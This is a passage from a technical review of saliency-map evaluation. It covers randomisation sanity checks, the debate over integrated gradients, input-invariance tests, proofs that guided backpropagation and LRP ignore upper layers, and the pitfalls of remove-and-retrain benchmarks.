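Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, IG gives these pixels zero for every network. Absolute values make all the other scores positive. The black pixels then share the lowest rank in both maps, which therefore agree about most of the image before the weights make any difference. If a fraction $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated, the rank correlation for a large image is

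$$\frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}.$$

This gives 0.86 when half the pixels are zero, in line with the simulation by Sundararajan and Taly, who found a value above 0.8. It gives 0.98 when 80% are zero, so two unrelated networks would appear to have nearly identical explanations.

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the cascading test on 50 MNIST images with signed scores, which put the zeros in the middle of the ranking, where they no longer create agreement. The correlation fell to 0.0.

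Sundararajan and Taly also tried keeping the absolute values and leaving out the black pixels. The correlation then dropped sharply once the output layer was random, but it levelled off at about 0.4 because IG multiplies an average gradient by the change in the pixel, which for a black baseline is the pixel's brightness. Bright pixels therefore tend to get larger scores than dim ones even if the gradients are random. When they multiplied the digits by random vectors and compared the products, the average correlation was 0.424. The map of the trained network resembled that of a randomised network about as much as two random maps of the same digit resemble each other, so the image accounted for all of the remaining similarity.

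The small network from the first section, $f = 3A + 5B$, shows how taking absolute values can hide a change in the attributions. At $(2, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, only unit $A$ is active and IG gives $(6, -3)$. Suppose randomisation changes the weight on $A$ from 3 to $-1$. IG now gives $(-2, 1)$, so the first feature lowers the score and the second raises it. But software usually rescales a map before drawing it. With the signs removed and the largest attribution set to 1, both maps become $(1, 0.5)$.

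The rescaling also hides the sum of the scores. By completeness, the scores in the example add up to 3 before the change and to $-1$ after it. Sundararajan and Taly observed that the sum for the original class approached zero as they randomised more layers of their MNIST network, because the network no longer gave that class a high score. They drew positive and negative scores separately and found that parts of a handwritten 8 flipped from one to the other, while the trained network's map had marked whole strokes.

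They said they had not shown IG to be trustworthy, only that the workshop paper had not shown it to be untrustworthy. They also agreed that people look at pictures rather than numbers, and that careless pictures can lose the relevant information. The explanation about brightness cannot be used to defend guided backpropagation, because that method does not multiply by the input.

### The October paper

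*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* replaced the workshop paper. Adebayo and colleagues kept the two ways of randomising weights and added Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. They randomised Inception v3 in 17 blocks, replacing the biases and normalisation parameters as well as the weights. They drew the random values from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

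The researchers now measured the similarity between maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations, one using absolute values and one keeping the signs. The other two, used only on ImageNet, were *SSIM*, an index of structural similarity between two images, and a correlation between *histograms of gradients*, which record the directions of edges in each part of a picture. To calibrate the measures, the researchers compared real maps with pure noise, and all four gave values close to zero.

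In the new *label-randomisation test*, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 7 might carry the label 2, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They argued that if an explanation of a medical scan stayed the same after the diagnoses had been assigned at random, it could not be explaining the relation between scans and diagnoses. One of the paper's reviewers was not fully convinced, because the features that help a network to memorise an image could also help it to classify the image. Even a perfect method's map might then not change completely when the labels changed, a problem that does not arise when the weights are randomised.

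| Method | Map after the weights are randomised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Stays almost the same | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Stays almost the same | Fail |
| Gradient times input | Keeps the outline of the object, but the signs change | Depends on the measure |
| Integrated gradients | Keeps the outline of the object, but the signs change | Depends on the measure |

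The plain gradient also changed substantially in the label test, as did *SmoothGrad*, which averages the gradients for several noisy copies of an image. Grad-CAM's maps broke up into disconnected patches. Guided backpropagation changed somewhat, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit when the network was trained only on random labels.

Adebayo and colleagues took a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones and drew the guided backpropagation map for one X-ray. They then replaced all the weights with random ones and drew the map again. The two maps are almost indistinguishable. A radiologist using such a map to check the network would see the same convincing picture of bones whether or not the network had been trained to estimate age.

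Guided backpropagation had already been shown in 2017 not to satisfy all the axioms. This experiment on an ordinary trained network found that, for practical purposes, the method's pictures do not depend on training. DeepLIFT did not satisfy all the axioms either, but *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and found that it was sensitive to the weights, as was every other tested method that leaves the backward pass unmodified.

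Two of the verdicts in the table have weaker support than the others. NIPS, which accepted the paper in 2018, published the reviews of the submitted draft. One reviewer noticed that the draft's Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to its guided backpropagation maps, even in a corner where Grad-CAM was zero. Guided Grad-CAM is the product of Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, so it should have been zero there too. The reviewer also thought the draft misdescribed guided backpropagation, and wondered if the code was wrong as well. The published paper defines both methods correctly. Guided Grad-CAM takes all its fine detail from guided backpropagation, so one would expect it to fail. But it multiplies that detail by a Grad-CAM map, which does change, so one would also expect at least the location of its bright areas to change.

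Grad-CAM's pass is also open to question. When the researchers measured similarity on Inception v3 by SSIM, Grad-CAM scored among the highest, along with the two methods that failed. This may be because its maps are smooth enlargements of a coarse grid, and smooth areas tend to look alike close up. If so, the measure is at fault. Even so, whether Grad-CAM passes or fails can depend on the measure, as it can for IG.

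Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the choice of tasks had confounded the tests' results, and Binder et al. (2022) showed that maps made of random noise score well when the randomisation starts at the network's top layer.

### What Adebayo and colleagues conceded about integrated gradients

A reviewer's summary of the submitted draft lists both integrated gradients and guided backpropagation among the methods whose maps hardly change. The published version includes integrated gradients in neither its list of methods that pass nor its list of those that fail.

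Adebayo and colleagues accepted the point about signs. They reported that with signed scores, the rank correlation for IG goes to zero almost as soon as the top layers are randomised. On Inception v3, the signed curves for IG, gradient times input and the plain gradient coincide. IG therefore did as well as the plain gradient, which passed the tests, on the measure that supports IG's defenders.

The researchers did not accept that this settled the matter. After they had randomised several blocks of the network, a person could still make out the bird in the IG map of a junco. Three of the four measures supported that impression: rank correlation with absolute values, SSIM and the histograms of gradients. In the label test, the digit remained visible, and the researchers thought an analyst might mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one. They also noted that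 rescaling a map removes the total required by completeness, and contended that completeness does not affect how people perceive the picture.

Multiplication by the input can explain the bird's visible outline, but black pixels cannot, since a photograph doesn't have a uniformly black background. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied ImageNet photographs by pairs of random vectors and compared the products, much as Sundararajan and Taly had done with digits. The products remained similar even when the random vectors were very different. Both groups found the same cause for the outline but disagreed about its importance, because one group was thinking mainly of the scores and the other of what people see.

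Sundararajan and Taly were right about the scores. Scrambling the signs in a map changes what it implies about the network, and an analyst who discards the signs loses much of the information that depends on the weights. Adebayo and colleagues had a good case about how the maps look, but their evidence was incomplete. A reviewer had asked what conclusions people are supposed to draw from saliency maps, and neither group asked viewers. The concern that an analyst would be misled rests on similarity measures and on the researchers' own visual inspection, which their paper warns against relying on.

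*Trustworthy Machine Learning* draws a stronger conclusion from the digits. It considers any method that multiplies by the input strange, and it sees a conflict between the label test and the completeness axiom. But completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, and a method could satisfy it by spreading the total evenly over all the pixels, including the black ones. The label test conflicts instead with the property that produces the outline, which is that IG gives zero to pixels that are the same in the input and the baseline. This property is reasonable even for a network trained on random labels. If the network's score for a picture of a 0 differs from its score for a black image, only the pixels of the 0 can have caused the difference. An outline of the digit is then a correct explanation, though it reveals little about the network.

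### Checking the linear-model formula

To explain why the gradient passes, Adebayo and colleagues analysed several methods on a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x$. The gradient is $w$, so a model with random weights gives white noise. For IG with baseline $\bar{x}$, they obtained $(x - \bar{x}) \odot w/2$, where $\odot$ means multiplying feature by feature, and concluded that IG on a random linear model returns a noisy version of the input.

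The formula fails completeness. Its scores add up to

$$\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\frac{w_i}{2} = \frac{f(x) - f(\bar{x})}{2},$$

which is half the required total. For the investor in the first section, it would give 52,500 and 5,000 dollars and leave half of the predicted 115,000 unexplained.

The error comes from ambiguous notation. The IG formula contains the derivative of $f$ at the point $\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})$, which for a linear model is $w$ everywhere. Adebayo and colleagues wrote it as the derivative of $f(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))$ with respect to $x$. Read literally, that derivative is $\alpha w$ by the chain rule, and integrating $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 introduces a factor of 1/2. The correct attribution is $(x - \bar{x}) \odot w$.

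Their conclusion still holds, because halving every score does not change the ranking of the pixels or the rescaled maps. The rank correlations also stay the same, so none of their tests could have caught the mistake, but a user who adds up the scores would find it at once.

### The edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues also measured how closely the maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and isn't affected by randomising the network. By SSIM, the maps from guided backpropagation and its variants were closest to that output, and they had also changed least in the tests. When the researchers blanked out everything in a photograph except its edges, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced much the same maps as before.

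To find out where the edges in saliency maps come from, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" analyses a network that applies a single 3-by-3 filter, passes the results through ReLUs and adds up their outputs. The derivative for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units, so it depends only on which nearby units are on. In an area of uniform brightness, the units are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same derivative. Near an edge, the pattern of active units is different, which changes the derivative.

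A row of six pixels with brightnesses 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 illustrates this. Each unit computes the ReLU of twice its own pixel minus the pixel to the left. Every unit is on except the fourth, where $2 \times 1 - 5$ is negative. The derivative of the units' sum with respect to the second pixel is $2 - 1 = 1$, because that pixel feeds its own unit with weight 2 and the next with weight $-1$. The same is true of the fifth pixel. The third pixel gets 2, because the unit to its right is off, and the fourth gets $-1$, because its own unit is off. The gradient map is therefore flat except at the step in brightness.

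These derivatives are exact, so raising the fourth pixel slightly does lower the score. An edge-like map can therefore be faithful, as NIPS reviewers objected when they read the draft. One pointed out that a one-layer convolutional network is itself a kind of edge detector, so a correct explanation of it should show edges. Another noted that ordinary networks also process edges. The maps' resemblance to an edge detector's output was a good reason for suspicion, but the case against guided backpropagation rests on the randomisation tests, in which its edges stayed the same while the network changed.

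### Shifting every input by a constant

A map should change when the network's function changes, and stay the same when a change in the data doesn't affect the prediction. Kindermans, Hooker, Adebayo and colleagues (2017) tested the second requirement in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, some months before the workshop paper. They trained a network on MNIST images in which black is 0 and white is 1. They then made a second version of the network for images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black is $-1$ and white is 0.

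The second network needs no retraining. If a unit in the first layer computes $w \cdot x + b$ and the researchers add a constant image $m$ to every input, they can change the unit's bias to $b - w \cdot m$. The unit then computes

$$w \cdot (x + m) + b - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + b,$$

exactly as before. All the weights and predictions are the same, and so are the gradients. Kindermans and colleagues proposed *input invariance* as a further axiom: the two networks should get the same map for corresponding images. Implementation invariance doesn't cover this case, because the networks give different outputs for the same list of numbers.

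The plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed, but gradient times input failed. Integrated gradients passed if the baseline was a black image, set to the lowest pixel value in each version of the data, and failed if the baseline was zero in both versions.

A one-pixel model shows why. Let $f_1(x) = 3x$, and let the input be a white pixel, $x = 1$. With baseline 0, which is black, IG gives 3. After the shift, white is 0, black is $-1$, and the model is $f_2(x) = 3(x + 1)$. IG still gives 3 if the baseline is black, but it gives 0 if the baseline stays at 0, because 0 now represents white and the input is compared with itself. Gradient times input also drops from 3 to 0.

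Kindermans and colleagues then broke the black baseline too. They added a checkerboard to every image instead of a uniform value, corrected the biases as before, and found a checkerboard in the IG map. In their last demonstration they chose a shift that would make gradient times input reproduce a hand-drawn cat. If the desired map is $\hat{s}$, the required shift is

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\partial f/\partial x} - x,$$

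since multiplying $x + m$ by the gradient then gives $\hat{s}$. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. A cat appeared in the maps of gradient times input and of IG with either baseline, as the explanation of why a network had recognised a digit.

IG would have passed all of these tests if the researchers had shifted the baseline along with the images. The change from baseline to input would then be the same in both versions, and so would the gradients along the line between them. In the tests it failed, the second network's baseline no longer corresponded to the first's, so IG measured a different change for each network. The results therefore say little against IG's formula, but they are a good reason not to treat zero as a neutral baseline without knowing how the data was prepared. An analyst would notice a cat in the map of a digit, but Kindermans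 and colleagues pointed out that a similar distortion in an audio or language model could easily go unnoticed.

Guided backpropagation passed the same test because it depends only on the weights and on which ReLUs are on, and the shift changes neither. An edge detector would also have passed the test with a uniform shift, because subtracting 1 from every pixel doesn't change the differences between neighbouring pixels.

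## Why some saliency methods ignore the upper layers: proofs from 2018 to 2025

The randomisation tests showed that guided backpropagation barely responds to a network's upper layers, but not why. The explanation came from probability theory and linear algebra, not game theory. A network of two ReLU units, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, illustrates its starting point. At the input $(1, 1)$ both units are on, with outputs 1 and 2. The table compares two possible output layers.

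| Class score | Value at $(1,1)$ | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1 - h_2$ | $-1$ | $(0, -1)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| $2h_1 - 5h_2$ | $-8$ | $(-3, -5)$ | $(2, 0)$ |

The gradients point in different directions, but guided backpropagation discards the negative signal at $h_2$. Only $h_1$ contributes in both cases, so the two maps are identical after the usual rescaling. The map is also wrong, because it attributes the first score entirely to $x_1$ even though that score equals $-x_2$ near this input.

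This example shows the mechanism but not full invariance, because guided backpropagation gives a different map, $(2, 1)$, for the score $h_1 + h_2$. Still, every map it can produce here is a non-negative combination of $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, so all of them lie within a 45-degree wedge, whereas the gradient can point in any direction. The proofs describe what happens to this restriction in networks with many units and layers.

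### Rebuilding the photograph from random filters

Nie, Zhang and Patel gave the first proof in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (May 2018), which appeared after Adebayo and colleagues' workshop paper and five months before their October paper. Nie and colleagues were responding to older observations, including Mahendran and Vedaldi's, that the sharpest maps looked alike whichever class they were supposed to explain.

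They analysed an untrained network with a convolutional layer of $N$ filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. Every weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$. Take one small patch $y$ of the image. Let $w_i$ be the weights of filter $i$, and $V_i$ the weight that connects its response at this patch to the class score. Up to a constant, guided backpropagation sends the following signal back to the patch:

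$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{ReLU}(V_i)\,w_i\,\mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0].$$

The ReLU around $V_i$ is the backward ReLU, which discards negative signals. The last factor is 1 if the filter's unit is on and 0 if it is off. With many filters the average approaches its expected value, and because $V_i$ and $w_i$ are independent, that is a product of two expectations:

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}.$$

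The first factor is a positive number that is the same for every class. The second is a copy of the patch $y$, because the filters that respond to $y$ point in all directions on its side of the space, so their components perpendicular to $y$ cancel and only the component along $y$ remains. The overlapping patches then add up to the photograph, so an untrained network produces a recognisable picture of its input whichever class the user chooses.

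The plain gradient uses $V_i$ instead of $\mathrm{ReLU}(V_i)$. Since $V_i$ averages to zero, the copy of the patch disappears and the map is noise, as it should be for random weights. The deconvnet keeps the backward ReLU but also sends signals through filters that are off. The full set of filters averages to zero, so the deconvnet also gives noise unless the network has max-pooling. The positions recorded at a max-pooling layer usually belong to units that are on, so they have roughly the same effect as the forward ReLU in guided backpropagation, and the deconvnet partly recovers the image.

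Leon Sixt pointed out an error in the published proof. The corrected version assumes that $\lVert y \rVert$ is the same for every patch, which is not true of any real photograph. Without this assumption, the formula gives the photograph with its dim areas brightened relative to its bright ones, so the result is still a picture of the input and does not depend on the class.

Small filters matter as much as the backward ReLU. The number of filters needed for a good copy of the image grows with the number of weights in each filter. Nie and colleagues estimated that about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, with 27 weights each, would bring the error below 0.1. A unit connected to every pixel of a 64-by-64 colour image has 12,288 weights, so by the same estimate a fully connected layer would need about 450 times as many units. In their experiments, a fully connected network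 with 70,000 hidden units still produced a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

Trained weights aren't independent random draws, so the theorem doesn't cover the networks people want to explain. Nie and colleagues argued that first-layer weights learn to respond to edges during training, which filters out patches without edges, and that guided backpropagation recovers the rest. This explanation fits the pictures well. Their argument that the result doesn't depend on the class is weaker. They observed that in VGG-16, a standard image classifier with 16 layers of weights, the weights leading into two units of the first fully connected layer had very similar histograms, and inferred that the two units send back almost the same signal. But a histogram shows how often each value occurs, not which connection has it, so similar histograms don't imply similar signals. The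 inference also doesn't use the backward ReLU, so it would apply equally to the plain gradient, whose maps do change with the class.

The experiments on trained networks are more convincing than this argument. Averaged across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet. In another test, Nie and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 labelled it a "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps hardly changed.

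In tests on partly trained networks, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map whether the upper layers were trained or random, once the convolutional layers up to the first one in the last block had their trained weights. Randomising only the first convolutional layer blurred the map. So guided backpropagation depends on the training of the lower layers.

### Non-negative matrices and the narrowing cone

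Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found an explanation that needs no random weights. It applies most directly to a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that passes relevance only along positive contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}^{+}}\,R_j, \qquad w^{+} = \max(0, w).$$

For a given image, the fractions in this formula are fixed numbers, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. The saliency map is the product of these matrices applied to the starting signal at the output.

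Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one third to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left, the split is 2/3 to 1/3 after one layer, 5/9 to 4/9 after two, and 41/81 to 40/81 after four. If it all starts on the right, the split after four layers is 40/81 to 41/81. The two maps are then almost identical, even though the relevance started on different units.

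The columns of the first matrix, nearest the image, span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces the columns with non-negative mixtures of themselves, which lie inside that cone. As the layers accumulate, the cone narrows towards a single line, and a matrix whose columns all lie on one line has *rank one*. Sixt and colleagues proved that products of non-negative matrices converge to rank one, excluding cases in which a column is zero or two columns are perpendicular. Once the product has rank one, the layers above can only rescale the whole map.

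In positive LRP, that number is the class score, because the rule conserves total relevance. Rescaling the map for display removes even the score. A method can therefore satisfy completeness at every layer and still produce a map that carries no information from the upper layers except the total relevance.

Negative entries can prevent the collapse. Up to scale, the matrix in the example is the one on the left below:

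$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Changing the sign of one entry gives the matrix on the right. Its columns are perpendicular, and so are the columns of all its powers. The exact derivative is a product of matrices with mixed signs, so it isn't forced into a shrinking cone, but it can still collapse. If both off-diagonal entries are $-1$, the columns of the product approach opposite directions along the same line.

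How quickly the cone narrows depends on how much each layer mixes its inputs, and if the layers came ever closer to passing each signal straight down, it could stop before reaching a line. A theorem about a limit also can't say whether 16 layers are enough. Sixt and colleagues therefore measured the convergence. They kept an image's forward pass fixed, started two random signals at an upper layer, sent both down with the method's own rule, and at each layer computed the cosine of the angle between them,

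$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

A cosine of 1 means the signals differ only in scale. In the two-unit example, the cosine rises from 0 to 0.8, 0.976, 0.997 and 0.9997. This is a numerical version of Mahendran and Vedaldi's neuron swap, whose results they judged by eye.

The tests used VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a deeper classifier, with 200 images. Guided backpropagation and the deconvnet failed, as expected. So did several methods that the 2018 tests had not covered:

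- LRP with its positive rule, and *Deep Taylor Decomposition*, the theory from which LRP's developers derived that rule.
- *Excitation backpropagation*, which also passes signals only through positive weights.
- *PatternAttribution*, which multiplies each weight on the backward pass by the matching entry of a pattern estimated from data.
- *RectGrad*, a stricter relative of guided backpropagation that blocks more of the signal.

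The basic rule of LRP isn't among them, because for ReLU networks it is essentially gradient times input.

DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input, was the only modified method in the comparison that did not converge. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but at each layer negative weights turn one kind into the other, so the two influence each other all the way down. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, each kind of contribution had its own chain of matrices, and the method converged like the rest. This is good evidence for the explanation, since they changed only the feature that is decisive according to the theory. It also implies that in any new method, negative scores have to reach the lower layers and interact with the positive ones, although the matrix with two negative entries shows that this doesn't guarantee success.

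The earlier axioms did not separate methods that ignore the upper layers from those that use them. Sundararajan and colleagues faulted both LRP and DeepLIFT for violating implementation invariance, although the positive version of LRP ignores the upper layers and DeepLIFT doesn't.

Sixt and colleagues also confirmed a bug in the code behind the October 2018 figure, which had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when the randomisation reached the early layers. With the bug fixed, the maps change when the early layers change, as Nie and colleagues had already found. The method still fails the randomisation test for the upper layers, where the network combines what it has detected into a decision.

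### A theory that could justify any map

LRP's failure was surprising because its supporters considered it unusually well founded. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) quote a review that lists a theoretical underpinning among the method's main advantages, and then examine that theory.

Deep Taylor Decomposition works through the network one layer at a time. For each unit it chooses a *root point*, a nearby input to the layer at which the unit's relevance is ideally zero, and credits each input with the derivative times the distance from the root. Sixt and Landgraf proved that the outcome depends on how the root points behave. If they stay fixed when the layer's input changes slightly, the whole procedure reduces to

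$$R(x) = R(\tilde{x}) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x}),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the root point in the input layer. This is gradient times input measured from a different starting point, although the theory's inventors had wanted something more stable than the gradient. If the root points move with the input, their own derivatives enter the formula, and since the theory barely restricts how they move, a suitable choice can produce any map at all. The positive rule is one such choice. Sixt and Landgraf contrast this with the Shapley value, which its axioms determine uniquely; Deep Taylor Decomposition has no comparable set of axioms.

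The standard rules also break the theory's assumption about root points. For a ReLU network, a root point is valid only if it lies in the same linear region as the input, and so has the same gradient. In a small random network, Sixt and Landgraf compared the gradients at 1,000 inputs with those at the corresponding root points, and every rule they tried chose some root points outside the input's region.

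Their other experiment concerned a benchmark that seemed to show LRP works. Leila Arras and colleagues had trained a network to answer questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects, where the relevant object is known. LRP's positive rule highlighted that object very well. Arras and colleagues suggested that the collapse described in 2020 might matter only for networks with very many layers.

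Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network, to 93.5% accuracy, and computed 1,000 maps. The map did not visibly change when they asked for an explanation of a wrong answer, such as "sphere" instead of "cube", but it did when they changed the question. This happens because the network receives an encoding of the question just above the convolutional layers. Locations that match the question produce stronger responses there, and the positive rule picks these up regardless of what the layers above do with them. The map therefore finds the object the question is about, and would still find it if the last layer were altered to give different answers. The method scored well on a benchmark with known correct answers, but changing only the class to be explained reveals this flaw.

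LRP's developers had noticed that maps could lose their connection to the class, and recommended using the positive rule in the convolutional layers and the basic rule in the fully connected ones. The combined maps do change with the class. According to Sixt and Landgraf, this works because convolutional layers hardly mix distant parts of an image. Signals from distant regions reach different pixels, so they are perpendicular, which is the case the rank-one theorem excludes. If the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions, the upper layers can make each of 64 regions brighter or darker, but the detail inside each region is still fixed, as in Guided Grad-CAM.

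### Why the maps resemble the input

The rank-one theorem explains why maps don't change with the class, but not why they look like the photograph. It also doesn't strictly cover guided backpropagation, which multiplies by the network's ordinary weights, negative ones included, and only then discards negative signals. The proof by Nie and colleagues covers both points but assumes the weights are random. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers a single explanation for guided backpropagation, RectGrad, LRP and Deep Taylor Decomposition, based on the fact that all four filter out negative signals.

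The core of the idea takes one line of algebra. In a first layer without constant terms, unit $i$ is on only if $w_i \cdot x > 0$. Guided backpropagation returns a map $m = \sum_i c_i w_i$, where the sum covers the units that are on and no $c_i$ is negative. Therefore

$$m \cdot x = \sum_i c_i\,(w_i \cdot x) \geq 0.$$

The upper layers determine the $c_i$, but whatever the values, the map's dot product with the input cannot be negative. In the two-unit network, the dot products with $(1, 1)$ are 1 and 2 for the guided backpropagation maps, and $-1$ and $-8$ for the gradients. In an image with thousands of pixels, a positive dot product is far from enough to make the map a recognisable picture, so the full theorems need further conditions on the weights, though weaker ones than Nie and colleagues assumed.

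Zheng and colleagues also tested a case in which the explanations lead to different predictions. They removed weights instead of replacing them with random ones. Under the rank-one account, the maps should have stayed the same, but they changed. This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns a limit, so real networks of moderate depth can still deviate from it. The result suggests, however, that maps change little under random weights partly because those weights still provide many active units whose weights average out towards the input.

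Some resistance to randomisation is legitimate. Binder et al. argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that randomising the upper layers can't make a feature relevant if the lower layers don't respond to it, so a faithful map will partly survive. This doesn't justify the methods discussed here, because their maps stay the same when the user asks about a different class, even with the weights intact.

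### How far the proofs went beyond the experiments

Researchers had seen the symptom in guided backpropagation in 2016, before the proofs, and the randomisation tests would have been enough to reject the method without any theory. The theory gave a reason to expect the same failure in other networks and images, including untested ones. It also showed that the sharpness people liked and the insensitivity to class they overlooked have the same cause, so any adjustment that keeps the backward ReLU is unlikely to remove the insensitivity while preserving the sharpness.

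The mathematics mattered more for LRP, because the method's reputation gave people little reason to doubt it. LRP had won the occlusion test of Samek and colleagues, it conserved the total by design, and it later did well against known correct answers. Anyone could have randomised the top layer and checked the map in minutes, but it took a theorem about non-negative matrices to give them a reason to. The proofs assume very many filters or very many layers, so experiments were still needed to show that ordinary classifiers are large enough for the effect to appear.

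The same mathematics also applies to *attention rollout*, a method built on different principles. It scores the inputs of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, by multiplying together matrices that record how much each position draws on every other. Each matrix has non-negative entries and rows that sum to 1. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's ages from blood measurements, and measured half the largest total difference between any two rows of the product. This value fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, while the models' accuracy barely changed. In the deep models, rollout therefore assigns almost the same mixture of inputs to every position.

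That mixture differed between trained and untrained models. Its distance from an even split was about 0.15 after training and 0.018 before, so attention rollout would pass a simple check that its scores change with the weights. Biccari and colleagues still advise against reading the scores as faithful attributions, because rollout leaves out most of what a transformer computes, including everything between attention steps.

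## Tests that contradict one another, 2018 to 2025

Adebayo and colleagues designed their 2018 tests to reject bad methods. Other researchers designed experiments to rank the methods, and often got conflicting rankings. Guided backpropagation failed the 2018 tests, while the plain gradient passed. In one later experiment neither did better than random guessing, and in another guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient.

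### Removing pixels and retraining

An occlusion test covers the highest-scored pixels and measures how far the class score falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much the covering itself can distort the result. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour, a trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a network of the same design trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

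Their own test, *remove and retrain*, therefore trains a new network after each removal:

1. Train a network and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scored 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If a map finds the important pixels, a new network trained without them has little to learn from, so lower accuracy means a better map. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of the methods on three collections of photographs. They trained five networks for each combination of variant, collection and share of pixels removed, 1,350 in all. For comparison, they also removed pixels at random and according to an edge detector.

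The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients (IG) with a black baseline did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from noisy copies of an image, did worse than a single map. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the maps before averaging them and one that takes their variance, did far better than the random ranking.

These results say less about faithfulness than they seem to, because the network that is scored is not the one that the maps explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, and their own demonstration on artificial data shows why it matters. They generated examples with 16 features,

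$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10},$$

where the sign of $z$ determines the label, $\eta$ is a strong disturbance shared by all the features, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is a little independent noise. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only four features contain any signal. The researchers then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that contain no signal. The accuracy of the original linear model fell quickly, while a retrained model lost nothing until 75% of the features were gone.

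Hooker and colleagues took this as evidence that retraining exposes a bad ranking. But the original model did use the 12 features. Least squares generally gives them nonzero weights because they reveal the disturbance, which the model can then subtract. The ranking was wrong about which features contain the signal, but removing the 12 did damage the model. Remove-and-retrain mainly measures the information in the data, while faithfulness concerns how a particular model uses that information.

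### A preference for blurry maps

The shape of the removed area also affects the score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of deleting random parts of bird photographs. With 30% of the pixels deleted individually, a retrained network still reached 72.69% accuracy, but with a single rectangle of the same area deleted, it reached only 43.84%. At 90%, the figures were 61.95% and 5.33%. A network can often do without a scattered pixel because the neighbouring pixels look much the same, but a rectangle may hide the whole bird. Hooker and colleagues had used scattered pixels as their random control, so a method could beat it just by producing maps with large connected patches.

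Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of existing methods. The blurred map scored better than the original in 76 of 81 comparisons. A different filter, which replaces each value in the map with the largest one nearby, improved the score in 74 of 81. The results were similar on a variant of the test that other researchers had designed to reduce its distortions.

Blurring cannot make a map more informative about the network, because the filter has access only to the map. In information theory this is the *data processing inequality*. If $A$ is the map, $k(A)$ the blurred map, $X$ the image, and $Z$ stands for the network and the attribution method, then

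$$I(Z; k(A) \mid X) \leq I(Z; A \mid X),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Song and colleagues also constructed an extreme case with two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, in which the label equals the first pixel. The original maps mark whichever pixel the network is supposed to rely on. If a researcher replaces them all with a map that always marks the first pixel, they no longer reveal anything about the network. Yet their score improves, because deleting the first pixel always deletes the label.

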